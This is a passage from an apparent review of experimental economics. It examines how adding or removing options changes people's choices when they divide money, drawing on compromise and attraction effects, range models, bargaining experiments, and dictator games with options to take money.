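Some other standards also predict that adding (12,0) makes people more likely to choose (10,2). One is the rule against taking the largest payoff. Another is Cox and colleagues' theory, because (12,0) lowers the other person's minimum payoff from 2 to 0 and so moves the reference point in the chooser's favour. Adding (7,4) is the cleanest of the three tests because it leaves the largest payoff, that reference point and the smallest gap unchanged, but it tests the attraction effect rather than the appeal of the middle. To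 test the appeal of the middle, an experimenter could add (6,9), which puts (8,5) between two other options and has the same gap of 3. But (6,9) moves Cox and colleagues' reference point exactly as (6,6) does.

### Two opposite models of range

An added option can also change how widely each payoff varies across the menu. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, people pay more attention to the attributes on which their options differ most. Someone comparing California with the Midwest, for example, may think too much about the weather. The value of an option is

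g(Δ₁) · u₁ + g(Δ₂) · u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the two attributes, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest utility that an attribute takes on the menu, and the weight g rises with Δ. Kőszegi and Szeidl suggest treating different people's utilities as different attributes when a choice affects several people.

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use the same formula but assume that the weight falls as the range widens. Saving $10 feels like less on a $1,000 purchase than on a $100 one. They also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so a bigger difference still counts for more.

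The two models predict opposite effects of adding (6,6). When only (10,2) and (8,5) are available, the chooser's payoff has a range of 2 and the other person's a range of 3. Adding (6,6) raises both ranges to 4, which doubles the chooser's and increases the other person's by a third. If people focus on what varies most, their own payoff gains weight relative to the other person's, which favours (10,2). If they think in relative terms, it loses weight, which favours (8,5).

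Adding (6,6) could shift choices between (10,2) and (8,5) in either direction, depending on the range model. A chooser who is ahead has a Fehr-Schmidt utility of (1 − β) times their own payoff plus β times the other's, and these two terms are the attributes. When only (10,2) and (8,5) are available, both range models keep the original cut-off of β = 0.4, below which people choose (10,2) and above which they choose (8,5). If a focuser weights each attribute by its range, adding (6,6) raises the cut-off to about 0.45, so people with β between 0.40 and 0.45 switch from (8,5) to (10,2). If a relative thinker weights each attribute by 1 divided by the square root of its range, the cut-off falls to about 0.31, so people with β between 0.31 and 0.40 switch from (10,2) to (8,5).

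With weights like these, neither model matches the consumer effects for all three added options. Adding (7,4) widens the range of the chooser's payoff from 2 to 3 and leaves the other person's at 3. Relative thinking then favours (8,5), as the attraction effect does, but focusing favours (10,2). Adding (12,0) widens the ranges to 4 and 5, so the chooser's range again grows by the larger proportion. Focusing again favours (10,2), this time in agreement with the compromise effect, while relative thinking still favours (8,5).

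Neither model gives an option extra value for being in the middle. Suppose someone cares equally about both payoffs and chooses among (10,2), (8,4) and (6,6). Each option adds up to 12, and both payoffs have a range of 4, so the weights are equal and the person is indifferent among the three. Bushong and colleagues acknowledge that neither model produces this form of the compromise effect.

The formula in *Pairwise Normalization* produces both consumer effects. It compares an option x with every other option y on the menu, one attribute at a time, and adds up the results:

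V(x) = sum over every other option y of [x₁ / (x₁ + y₁) + x₂ / (x₂ + y₂)]

The comparison with (6,6) adds 0.88 to the value of (10,2) and 1.03 to the value of (8,5). With (7,4), the figures are 0.92 and 1.09, and with (12,0) they are 1.45 and 1.40. Each added option thus favors the allocation that the consumer effects predict. But the formula counts the other person's payoff as much as the chooser's own, so it ranks (8,5) above (10,2) even without an added option. If we count the chooser's payoff four times as much as the other person's, (8,5) and (10,2) are almost tied. Then (6,6) and (7,4) add practically the same amount to both, and only (12,0) still favors one over the other. A compromise effect may therefore be hard to find among people who care mostly about their own payoff.

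### Which way do wider ranges push people?

In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested the two range models against each other by asking 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts were always the same, paying £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. The other two varied so that either pay or work had a wide range. If people think in relative terms, widening the range of pay should make the extra 50 pence look small and draw them to the £2.20 contract. If they focus more on whatever has the wider range, it should draw them to the £2.70 contract.

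| Contracts | Ranked £2.20 above £2.70 when pay varied widely | Ranked £2.20 above £2.70 when work varied widely |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and one kind of task | 47% | 48% |
| Pay and three kinds of task | 31% | 43% |
| Pay and one kind of task, with a bonus for deciding within 30 seconds | 50% | 59% |

Range made no difference in the simple contracts. People focused when they were in a hurry or when the contracts had four attributes. Bushong and colleagues had found an effect of about 10 percentage points toward relative thinking with a similar two-attribute design, so the evidence on simple choices conflicts.

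A division between two people has only two attributes, so people who take their time over the worked menu should respond little to range or lean towards (8,5). People in a hurry may lean towards (10,2). However, the contracts affected only the person choosing, and range may not affect how much people care about a stranger's payoff in the same way as it affects how much they mind counting symbols.

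### Options that are hard to compare

Some people may switch between (10,2) and (8,5) because they aren't sure which they prefer. In Shubatt and Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people have stable preferences but get only a noisy impression of how any two options compare. The impression is clearer when

(difference in total value) / (sum of the differences on each attribute, ignoring sign)

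is larger. The ratio is 1 when one option is better in every respect, because nothing has to be traded off. It is 0 when the advantages exactly cancel.

Someone with β = 0.35 slightly prefers (10,2) to (8,5), valuing (10,2) at 7.2, (8,5) at 6.95 and (6,6) at 6. The ratio is only 0.11 for (10,2) against (8,5), so these two are hard to compare. It is 0.30 for (10,2) against (6,6) and 0.58 for (8,5) against (6,6). The person sees more clearly that (8,5) beats (6,6) than that (10,2) does, and takes this as a sign that (8,5) is good. Shubatt and Yang prove that if two options are hard enough to compare, adding a third that is worse than both makes people choose, more than half the time, whichever of the two is easier to compare with it, even if that option is slightly worse than the other.

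The decoy (7,4) should work even better, since its ratio with (8,5) is 1. But adding (12,0) should make (10,2) look worse, the opposite of the compromise effect, because this person likes (12,0) best and can see its advantage over (10,2) more clearly than its advantage over (8,5).

The table shows which of the old allocations gains on the other under each account.

| Added option | Compromise and attraction effects | Fairest option as standard, with a squared cost | Focusing | Relative thinking | Hard comparisons |
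|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,6) | (8,5) | (8,5) | (10,2) | (8,5) | (8,5) |
| (7,4) | (8,5) | neither | (10,2) | (8,5) | (8,5) |
| (12,0) | (10,2) | neither | (10,2) | (8,5) | (8,5) |

Relative thinking and hard comparisons give the same predictions here, but an experimenter could tell them apart by showing people the same menu twice. Relative thinkers should choose the same way each time, whereas people who find the comparison hard should often change their choice. In Shubatt and Yang's data on goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. The hard-comparison account also predicts that (6,6) should make people more likely to choose (8,5) even if they can see (6,6) but aren't allowed to take it. Shame at passing over a fairer allocation shouldn't arise in that case, because the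 chooser couldn't have taken it.

### Bargaining with one unequal contract or two

Economists have tested the compromise and attraction effects on divisions of money mainly by having pairs of people bargain. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) gave 112 people at the University of East Anglia 22 lists of allocations (called contracts). Participants usually faced a different partner for each list. Each pair had 120 seconds to exchange messages and click on contracts. Once both had clicked on the same contract, the agreement was binding. If they ran out of time, neither got anything. Three of the 22 rounds counted for payment, at 20 points to the pound.

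Half of the lists contained an equal contract and one unequal contract, such as (50,50) and (40,120). The other half also contained the mirror image of the unequal contract, in this case (120,40), which made the equal contract the middle one.

| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Pairs agreeing on equality, one unequal contract | Pairs agreeing on equality, with its mirror image too |
|---|---|---|---|
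| (80,80) | (40,120) | 93% | 95% |
| (70,70) | (40,120) | 91% | 83% |
| (60,60) | (40,120) | 64% | 79% |
| (50,50) | (40,120) | 32% | 46% |
| (50,50) | (40,70) | 61% | 71% |
| (50,50) | (40,240) | 30% | 36% |

In the other five comparisons, an unequal contract paid each person at least as much as the equal one, and few pairs agreed on the equal contract. Across all eleven, adding the mirror image raised agreement on the equal contract from 35% to 40% on average. This increase violates Regularity, but it is barely statistically significant, and only two of the eleven differences were individually significant.

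The equal contract may also have gained because it was an obvious way out of a deadlock, which has nothing to do with liking the middle. When there were two unequal contracts, each person could hold out for the one that favoured them. Many pairs played rock-paper-scissors to decide between the two, and disagreements rose from 3% to 8%.

### Bargaining with decoys

In a later study, Galeotti and colleagues tested both effects directly, with the same procedure and 272 participants. They began with four pairs of contracts and varied the third contract they added to each. The table gives the percentage of the 136 bargaining pairs that agreed on each contract in each of the 22 games.

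| First and second contract | Added contract | Contract it should help | First | Second | Added | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40,60), (60,40) | none | – | 46 | 46 | – | 8 |
| | (80,20) | (60,40), as the middle | 35 | 55 | 3 | 7 |
| | (50,30) | (60,40), by attraction | 38 | 52 | 2 | 7 |
| (40,120), (80,80) | none | – | 2 | 98 | – | 0 |
| | (20,140) | (40,120), as the middle | 1 | 97 | 1 | 1 |
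| | (20,100) | (40,120), by attraction | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| (40,120), (60,60) | none | – | 7 | 92 | – | 1 |
| | (5,155) | (40,120), as the middle | 8 | 87 | 0 | 5 |
| | (30,130) | (40,120), as the middle | 11 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| | (120,40) | (60,60), as the middle | 4 | 91 | 4 | 1 |
| | (155,5) | (60,60), as the middle | 7 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| | (70,40) | (60,60), as the middle | 4 | 91 | 2 | 2 |
| | (30,110) | (40,120), by attraction | 10 | 87 | 0 | 4 |
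| | (50,50) | (60,60), by attraction | 6 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| | (30,30) | neither | 7 | 90 | 0 | 3 |
| (40,120), (65,55) | none | – | 18 | 75 | – | 7 |
| | (30,130) | (40,120), as the middle | 18 | 75 | 1 | 7 |
| | (120,40) | (65,55), as the middle | 5 | 88 | 1 | 6 |
| | (50,50) | (65,55), by attraction | 9 | 73 | 14 | 4 |
| | (55,45) | (65,55), by attraction | 11 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| | (30,110) | (40,120), by attraction | 18 | 79 | 1 | 2 |
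| | (30,30) | neither | 13 | 85 | 1 | 2 |

The choice between (40,60) and (60,40) is the simplest case, because the two contracts are equally unequal and have the same total. Adding (80,20) raised agreement on (60,40) from 46% to 55%, and from 46% to 54% when Galeotti and colleagues repeated the game with new participants. A standard set by the fairest contract can't explain this, since the smallest gap between payoffs is 20 with or without (80,20). The attraction effect of (50,30) was smaller, about 6 points in both experiments, and wasn't significant in either experiment alone.

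Decoys also helped the nearly equal contract (65,55) against (40,120). Agreement on (65,55) rose from 75% to 88% when adding (120,40) made it the middle contract. It also rose to 88% when the added contract was (55,45), which is worse for both people than (65,55). Both results held up in the second experiment. But no decoy significantly raised agreement on (40,120), whichever contract it was competing with. Adding (30,130) makes the more unequal of the two original contracts the middle one, as adding (12,0) does in the worked menu, but agreement on (40,120) stayed at 18%. People in these experiments moved towards the middle contract when this made the outcome fairer, but not when it made the outcome less fair.

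Decoys had the least effect when one of the original contracts was exactly equal. None made a real difference to the choice between (80,80) and (40,120). This is partly because (80,80) already had 98% of agreements, so its share could hardly rise. But the share of (40,120) had plenty of room to rise, and decoys didn't raise it either. Galeotti and colleagues think that an equal contract with a high total is such an obvious choice that bargainers hardly consider where the other contracts lie relative to it. In their second experiment, they therefore made the equal contract less attractive by lowering it from (60,60) to (50,50), with (120,40) as the alternative. Adding (40,120) then raised agreement on (50,50) from 69% to 77%.

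An equal contract can also fail as a decoy. When (50,50) was added to (40,120) and (65,55), 14% of pairs agreed on (50,50), and pairs agreed on (65,55) no more often than before. The addition should have helped (65,55), which pays both people more than (50,50) does. In the worked menu, (6,6) might draw people to itself in the same way. None of these games adds an equal contract that makes another contract the middle one, so they aren't direct evidence of how (6,6) affects the choice of (8,5).

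The size of these effects may depend on who takes part. Given only (50,50) and one unequal contract, either (40,120) or (120,40), 32% of pairs agreed on equality in the 2018 experiment and 69% in the later one. Adding the other unequal contract raised these figures by 14 and 8 points, so the direction of the effect is more dependable than any particular percentage.

### Why an agreement is not a preference

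A shopper who chooses a middle car cares about both safety and fuel economy. A selfish bargainer cares only about their own payoff, but can't just take the contract that pays them most, because the other person has to agree. Pairs may therefore settle on a middle contract even though neither person prefers it.

An added option can break a tie under Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour's fallback bargaining rule. Both people rank the contracts. If they have the same favourite, they agree on it. If not, they look for a contract that both rank first or second, and so on down the list. Suppose two selfish people bargain over (40,60) and (60,40), where the first number is the first person's payoff. Each prefers a different contract, and the rule doesn't favour either. If (80,20) is added, the first person ranks the contracts (80,20), (60,40), (40,60), and the second person ranks them in the opposite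 order. Only (60,40) is in the top two for both, so they agree on it. Adding (50,30) instead has the same result, because it pushes (40,60) down to third place for the first person.

The pair's choice has shifted towards (60,40), but neither person has changed how they rank (40,60) and (60,40). The same rule picks (8,5) if two selfish people bargain over (10,2), (8,5) and (6,6). A violation of Regularity in bargaining data is therefore weaker evidence that individuals reversed their preferences than a violation in dictators' choices. But the fallback rule can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that every decoy will work, including those that didn't lead people to choose (40,120) more often.

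An added contract may also change what people can credibly demand. Someone who could ask for (80,20) can present (60,40) as a concession, and the other person can no longer object that (60,40) is the worst contract on the list. Pairs also agreed about 10% faster on average with a decoy, perhaps because it gave them a reason to settle on one contract. Reasons like these help two people coordinate, which someone dividing money alone doesn't need to do.

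The participants also changed partners between games, so no pair bargained both with and without the decoy. In an ultimatum game, where Maus, Montero and Sefton have tried greedy decoys, the proposer chooses the offer alone but must still worry about being refused. A dictator doesn't have to persuade a partner or worry about refusal, so a dictator who moves from (10,2) to (8,5) when (6,6) is added gives much clearer evidence of a change in preference.

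## Do people who divide money change their choice when the options change?

If a dictator's choice between (10,2) and (8,5) depends on whether (6,6) is available, then neither bargaining tactics, reciprocity, nor a fixed ranking of payoffs can explain that choice.

### Taking options away

Sandbu tested whether people who decide alone change how they divide money when the options change. The four small ultimatum games couldn't settle this because their results have two possible explanations. Responders may have been reciprocating, which is a natural reading of these games and how researchers often explain choices that depend on the menu. They may also have judged 8/2 by what was possible in the game, regardless of who was responsible for it.

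He used truncated dictator games, in which the experimenter limits how the dictator can split the money. Suppose a dictator with 12 can give any whole number up to 6 in the full game and up to 4 in the truncated one. Dictators who gave 5 or 6 have to change, so we can't tell from this whether they are consistent. But a dictator who gave 3 can still give 3, and will if they chose it by a fixed ranking. Someone who always gives half of the maximum allowed will drop from 3 to 2. This person chooses (9,3) over (10,2) on the longer menu and (10,2) over (9,3) on the shorter one, which violates condition alpha. Removing (6,6) from the menu in the worked example is the same kind of truncation.

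Sandbu found that reversals of choice depended systematically on how the options changed. Careless people would also reverse some choices, but their reversals wouldn't depend on the options. He concludes that a desire to reward good intentions and punish bad ones can't explain the pattern, because a dictator has nobody's intentions to respond to.

If people's choices depend on the available options even when nobody has done anything to them, some of the extra refusals of 8/2 in the ultimatum games may have the same cause and not come from resentment. But resentment still matters. In the experiment with dice, people punished person A far more when A chose the move than when the dice did, even though the possible moves were the same. A standard based on what was possible should have led to the same punishment in both cases.

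Truncating the menu also changes several things at once. In the illustration, cutting off gifts of 5 and 6 removes the equal split, lowers the most the recipient could get and moves the middle of the menu from 3 to 2. If the gift then fell from 3 to 2, a fairness standard, a moral reference point or a liking for the middle could explain it.

### Letting dictators take money

Other experimenters have added more selfish options. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found that adding an option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave. His participants were students at the University of Maryland. Both people in a pair had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to keep or pass on in steps of 50 cents. Keeping it all left the dictator with $10 and the other person with $5, while passing on $2.50 left each with $7.50. In a second version the dictator could also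 take $1, and in a third, any amount up to $5. A fourth version also let dictators take up to $5, but everyone first earned their money by handling mail for a charity for 30 minutes. Each student took part in only one version.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
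| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the same share of givers in the first three versions. For instance, the option to take $1 adds (11,4) to the menu, which is worth 11 − 7β. For a dictator with β = 0.6, that option is worth 6.8, compared with 7 for (10,5) and 7.5 for the equal split, so the dictator still shares equally. But the share of givers fell each time the menu was extended.

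Of the 47 dictators with earned money, 31 neither gave nor took, 13 took something and three gave. In the version with unearned money, the menu and payoffs were the same, but the median dictator took $4.50. No fixed ranking of payoff pairs can explain that difference, so people also care about where the money came from.

In *Dictator game giving*, Bardsley (2008) also found that the option to take could make people selfish instead of generous. Engelmann and Strobel describe two of his games, both of which start with £10 for the dictator and £5 for the recipient. The dictator can only give in one game and only take in the other, up to £3. Leaving the split unchanged is therefore the most selfish choice in the giving game but the kindest in the taking game. Significantly more people gave something in the giving game than took nothing in the taking game.

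Engelmann and Strobel see less inconsistency in these data. About 45% of people made the most selfish choice in both games. About 25% equalised the payoffs in the giving game, and about 15% took nothing in the taking game. The inconsistency comes mainly from people who chose something in between. When Bardsley let people take as well as give in an ordinary giving game, giving fell, but not significantly.

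### Which rule the taking games break

Economists usually assume that tastes over payoffs are convex. When each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar, a dictator with convex tastes has a favourite transfer and likes other transfers less the further they are from it. Someone whose favourite is to give $2 likes giving $1 less, giving nothing less still, and taking $1 least of all. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-Based Altruism*, point out that an option to take should therefore affect only people who would otherwise have given nothing. Results from the taking games contradict this prediction, and they conclude that tastes may not be convex.

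Condition alpha is less demanding. Suppose a dictator gives $2 when only giving is possible. If they take $1 once taking is allowed, alpha holds, because taking $1 wasn't on the shorter menu. If they switch to giving nothing, alpha fails, because they could have given nothing before and preferred to give $2. List's students each saw only one menu, so we can't tell how many would have done either. In Bardsley's pair of games, (10,5) is the only allocation on both menus, so any choice from one and any choice from the other fit some fixed ranking. For example, preferring both (8,7) and (12,3) to (10,5) is unusual but consistent.

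List's data weakly suggest that Regularity failed. When dictators could only give, seven of the 24 (29%) gave nothing. When they could also take $1, the mean transfer and the average gift among givers imply that between 10 and 15 of the 46 did so, and that between 15 and 20 (33% to 43%) neither gave nor took. With groups this small, a rise from 29% to even 43% could easily be chance. The taking games are strong evidence against convex tastes but weak evidence that people reversed their preferences.

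Engelmann and Strobel suggest that some people may also place a special value on exact equality. An option to take makes equality more expensive. In List's experiment, a dictator who chose the equal split gave up $2.50 compared with the most selfish choice when only giving was possible, $3.50 when they could take $1, and $7.50 when they could take $5. Someone willing to pay up to $3 for an exact tie would share equally in the first case and take the money in the other two. Their ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, with (11,4) worth $11 to them, the equal split $10.50 and (10,5) $10. Engelmann and Strobel propose giving the same people menus with and without the option to take, to see whether the option makes them generally less generous or moves some of them straight from equality to the most selfish choice.

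### A bad lottery and an extra button

Some people want to take money, so it isn't surprising that they take it when they can. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger instead added an option that few people should want, an unattractive lottery. In their experiment, published in 2008, the median dictator gave 41% of the money in a standard game and nothing when the lottery was also available.

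A median of zero means that at least half of the dictators gave nothing, compared with fewer than half in the standard game. If hardly anyone played the lottery, then adding a poor alternative led more people to keep everything, which violates Regularity. This would also be hard to explain with a fairness standard, since the lottery makes no fairer division possible. One explanation is that dictators who can only give or not give feel that the experimenter expects a gift, and the lottery makes this expectation less obvious.

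Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, varied how people entered their choice without adding a new outcome. Two workers had each done a 10-minute task and then chosen a lottery ticket over a sure 140 points. One won 400 points, worth $4, and the other got nothing. A spectator could move 0 to 400 points from the winner to the loser. In one group, 106 spectators typed a number. In the other, 100 spectators first clicked either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and typed a number only if they chose to redistribute.

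| | Typed a number | Chose whether to redistribute first |
|---|---|---|
| Moved nothing | 12.3% | 38.0% |
| Split the points equally | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Moved all the points to the loser | 12% | 1% |
| Average number of points moved | 169.4 | 101.6 |

Equal splits were more than three times as common as doing nothing in the group that typed a number, but less common than doing nothing in the group with the extra step. If people had a fixed taste for equality, the groups would not have differed, because both could choose exactly the same divisions. An earlier run with a slightly different procedure had a similar result, with the average falling from 157.0 points to 85.8.

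Spectators don't need an excuse to keep money. Telle and Tjøtta suggest that some may have wanted a way out of an awkward decision, or may have taken the button as a sign that leaving things alone was proper, since both workers had chosen to gamble. Some spectators may have wanted to finish sooner. Those who clicked that they didn't want to redistribute took 931 seconds to complete the whole experiment, compared with 1,146 seconds for those who clicked that they did. But people who typed zero were also quicker than people who typed something else, so people who leave things alone may simply be quicker in general.

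The size of the effect is uncertain. In the group that typed a number, 12% moved all 400 points to the loser, which only swaps the rich worker and the poor one. Some of them may have misread the question and meant to leave 400 points with the winner. If all of them did, about 24% of that group wanted no change, and the extra step raised that share by about 14 percentage points instead of 26. The stakes were also low, because Telle and Tjøtta carried out the decisions of only a few randomly drawn spectators.

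### Hints from the experimenter

Participants may work out from the menu what the experimenter wants them to do, which is known as an experimenter demand effect. List describes the standard dictator game as a person in authority handing a student some money and asking if they would like to share it. The student can avoid looking selfish only by giving. If taking is also possible, the student can look fairly decent by leaving the other person's money alone. Bardsley argues that his data favour the view that giving is a product of the experiment. *Choice-set effects in dictator game*, a 2016 conference abstract, describes the demand effect as making giving seem proper in a game about giving and taking seem proper in a game about taking.

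Other evidence suggests that dictators respond to their surroundings. Engelmann and Strobel report that giving falls by about half when even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. When dictators had also earned the money in a quiz, between 92% and 97% gave nothing. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of such experiments, reports that people choosing between a larger total and an equal division are more likely to choose the larger total if the experimenter calls it "more generous", and more likely to choose the equal division if the experimenter calls that "more fair".

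These findings don't settle whether people want to please the experimenter or do the right thing, because people with either motive can look to the available options for guidance. In either case, the options should matter less to people who have other ways of telling what is appropriate. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, made the game less abstract by letting recipients decide whether to take part. They replicated the effect of options to take money in the usual game, but found that it was negligible when recipients had opted in. Perhaps dictators find it easier to decide what a recipient is owed when the recipient has chosen to take part.

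### Standards that the menu may not change

List prefers an explanation based on social norms. He argues that when a dictator can take money, giving nothing is no longer the most selfish choice, so the dictator feels entitled to give nothing. This differs from the view that people judge themselves by the fairest option available. The equal split was the fairest option in all of List's versions, so that standard should have stayed the same.

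The standard may depend on more than the available options. In *Meta-Context and Choice-Set Effects in Mini-Dictator Games*, people chose between two divisions at a time and rated how appropriate the choices were. Their ratings reflected a wider set of divisions, including some they couldn't choose. A person choosing between (10,2) and (8,5) may likewise already have an equal split in mind. If so, adding (6,6) lets them choose it without making (10,2) look any worse.

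### Tastes that flatten out

Breitmoser and Vorjohann explain giving and taking without any appeal to hints or to shame. In their model, a dictator judges both people's payoffs against reference points, in a way that Breitmoser and Vorjohann borrow from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice under risk. Losses hurt more than gains of the same size please, and each additional dollar matters less the further a payoff is from the reference point. A simple version is:

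U = v(own payoff − own reference point) + w · v(other's payoff − other's reference point)

Here v(z) = √z if z is zero or positive, v(z) = −2√(−z) if z is negative, and w is the weight on the other person. Suppose that w is 0.2 and that the reference points are $5 for the dictator and $7 for the recipient. List's game then looks like this:

| Choice | Allocation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give $2 | (8,7) | 1.73 |
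| Give nothing | (10,5) | 1.67 |
| Take $1 | (11,4) | 1.76 |
| Take $5 | (15,0) | 2.10 |

This dictator gives $2 if only giving is possible, takes $1 if that is the most they can take, and takes all $5 if they can. Giving nothing leaves the recipient $2 short of the reference point, which already does most of the harm. Each further dollar taken adds less harm than the last, which explains why people who take money tend to take as much as possible. The reference points are the same on every menu in this example, so the dictator ranks the options the same way every time and never violates alpha.

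If an experimenter moves a dollar of the starting money from the dictator to the recipient, a dictator with a fixed ranking of payoff pairs should cut the gift by a dollar to reach the same final allocation. In *Welfare-Based Altruism*, Breitmoser and Vorjohann report that dictators consistently cut their gifts by less than that. No fixed ranking can explain this result, but the full model can, because its reference points move with people's other income.

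Breitmoser and Vorjohann fitted the model to the same laboratory data they used to test its predictions. The estimated reference points had similar distributions in four kinds of experiment: ordinary dictator games, games in which the recipient also starts with money, taking games, and games with a way out. In each, people fell into three groups, which they call non-givers, altruistic givers and social-pressure givers. The model therefore didn't need new reference points for each experiment.

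The model may also be closer to an explanation based on norms than it first appears. Breitmoser and Vorjohann used it to calculate the well-being of the worse-off person after each possible action in Krupka and Weber's dictator games. These figures correlated strongly with how socially appropriate Krupka and Weber's participants had rated the actions. If people's norms favour whatever helps the worse-off person most, people who follow norms and people who care about others' well-being will often make the same choices. The data can't rule out experimenter demand either, because a participant's guess about what the experimenter wants may affect the estimated reference point.

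### What follows for (6,6)

Only the dictator games of Maus, Montero and Sefton, and the probabilistic dictator games, in which people divide chances of winning, test the worked example by offering two unequal allocations and then adding an equal one. Among the others, List and Bardsley added more selfish choices, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger added a lottery, and Telle and Tjøtta added a button. Sandbu's truncated games come closest to the worked example, because they show that a dictator's choice between two allocations can depend on which other options are available.

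We can't tell from the taking games which way adding (6,6) would push people. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reference point in Breitmoser and Vorjohann's model is the lowest payoff that the person could get. Adding (6,6) then lowers the chooser's reference point from 8 to 6, so the difference between payoffs of 10 and 8 matters less. The value of w above which people prefer (8,5) to (10,2) falls from 0.82 to 0.34, and people whose w is between these values switch from (10,2) to (8,5).

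Someone with the square-root cost of shame has a utility equal to their own payoff minus 1.2√d, where d is again the shortfall from the fairest option. In List's game, they value the equal split at 7.5, (10,5) at 7.32 and (11,4) at 7.83, so they too share equally when they can only give, but take $1 when taking is allowed. In the worked menu, they switch from (8,5) to (10,2) when (6,6) is added.

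Both models can therefore explain why people who would give also take, but they predict opposite effects of adding (6,6). The closest evidence, from Cox and colleagues' smaller and larger menus, weakly supports a move towards (8,5).

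## Is an exactly equal split special?

Adding (6.1,5.9) instead of (6,6) to the worked menu can show whether people want an exact tie or just a small gap. They may want a tie for its own sake, or because they want others to see them offer one.

### A kink but no jump

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a person who divides 12 and keeps 6 + z has a utility of:

U = 6 + (1 − 2β)z if z is zero or positive

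U = 6 + (1 + 2α)z if z is zero or negative

Both lines give a utility of 6 at the equal split, where z is zero. Utility has a kink there, meaning that its slope changes, but it doesn't jump. For a person with β = 0.6 and α = 1, keeping 6.1 gives a utility of 5.98, and keeping 5.9 gives 5.7.

The kink at the equal split matters more on one side than the other. Suppose a dictator dividing 20 can choose either (16,4), which is worth 16 − 12β to the dictator, or one fairer allocation.

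| Fairer allocation | Its utility | The dictator prefers it to (16,4) if |
|---|---|---|
| (11,9) | 11 − 2β | β is above 0.5 |
| (10,10) | 10 | β is above 0.5 |
| (9,11) | 9 − 2α | β is above 0.58 + 0.17α |

Replacing (10,10) with (11,9) changes nobody's choice, because each unit the dictator gives up still narrows the gap by 2. Replacing it with (9,11) leaves the dictator with less than the recipient. Because β cannot exceed α in the theory, only people with β above 0.7 could then prefer the fairer allocation.

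In an ultimatum game, proposers also have to consider refusals. If responders have the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% refuse (16,4) and all accept any of the fairer offers. Every proposer should then offer (10,10) or (11,9) if it is available. When the fairer offer is (9,11), only the 10% of proposers with α = 4 should offer (16,4).

Engelmann and Strobel suggest that some people place a special value on exact equality, which leads to a different prediction. If a tie is worth an extra 2 to the dictator, a dictator with β above a third prefers (10,10) to (16,4), but β must still be above 0.5 for the dictator to prefer (11,9) to (16,4). Replacing (10,10) with (11,9) should then make fair choices rarer.

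### Removing the equal split

In *The relevance of equal splits* (1998), Güth, Huck and Müller modified a small ultimatum game that Bolton and Zwick had used in 1995, in which proposers could offer an exactly equal split. They replaced that split with a nearly equal one, which slightly favored the proposer in one version and the responder in the other. Proposers then made fair offers less often. Güth and colleagues call this a "behavioral discontinuity", since such a small change shouldn't matter if behavior is robust. The journal version, *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, appeared in 2001.

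The Fehr-Schmidt formula can explain some decline when the near-equal split favours the responder, but not when it favours the proposer. A special liking for ties would explain both cases, and so would a change in what proposers expect. A proposer who thinks responders are angriest about missing out on an equal split may be more willing to try an unequal offer when no equal split exists. The equal split would then matter because proposers fear refusal, even if they had no special liking for it.

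Miller Moya and Ubeda (2014), in *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games*, tried to replicate the result online, then ran a second experiment with forty small ultimatum games to see whether the equal split, or any other division, stood out. They found no support for the idea that people gravitate to the equal split because it stands out. Instead, it mattered who ended up ahead. People expected proposers to behave selfishly when the unselfish option would have reversed the two people's initial positions, and there was a norm against "hyper-fair" offers, which give the responder more than half.

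This is roughly what the kink predicts, since a proposer who falls behind starts to lose utility through α. It also fits the view of the Zurich students who thought it excusable to keep 8 of 10 when the only alternative was to keep 2. But relative position can't explain why fair offers would become rarer when the nearly equal split leaves the proposer slightly ahead. The forty games are the broader test, because the original finding rests on one small change to one game.

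### An equal split against a 60-40 split

*Essays on Social Reference Points and the Compromise Effect in Bargaining* (Maus, 2024) reports an experiment, conducted with Montero and Sefton, in which 110 University of Nottingham students divided £20. Every menu contained (16,4) and a fair option, either (10,10) or (12,8). Some menus also included a third option, either the greedier (18,2) or the generous (4,16), making six menus in all.

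Everyone faced all six menus as both proposer and recipient in three games: an ultimatum game, a dictator game and a random-proposal game, in which the offer is random but the responder can still refuse it. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept. Partners changed from menu to menu, nobody learned what their partners had done until the end, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

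These menus show whether an equal split that is already available changes the effect of adding another option. Unlike the worked example, none of them adds an equal split to two unequal allocations.

The table gives the percentage of responders who refused (16,4).

| Fair option | Added option | Refused when a person proposed | Refused when chance proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,8) | none | 57% | 40% |
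| (12,8) | (18,2) | 48% | 35% |
| (12,8) | (4,16) | 54% | 39% |
| (10,10) | none | 53% | 39% |
| (10,10) | (18,2) | 50% | 37% |
| (10,10) | (4,16) | 55% | 40% |

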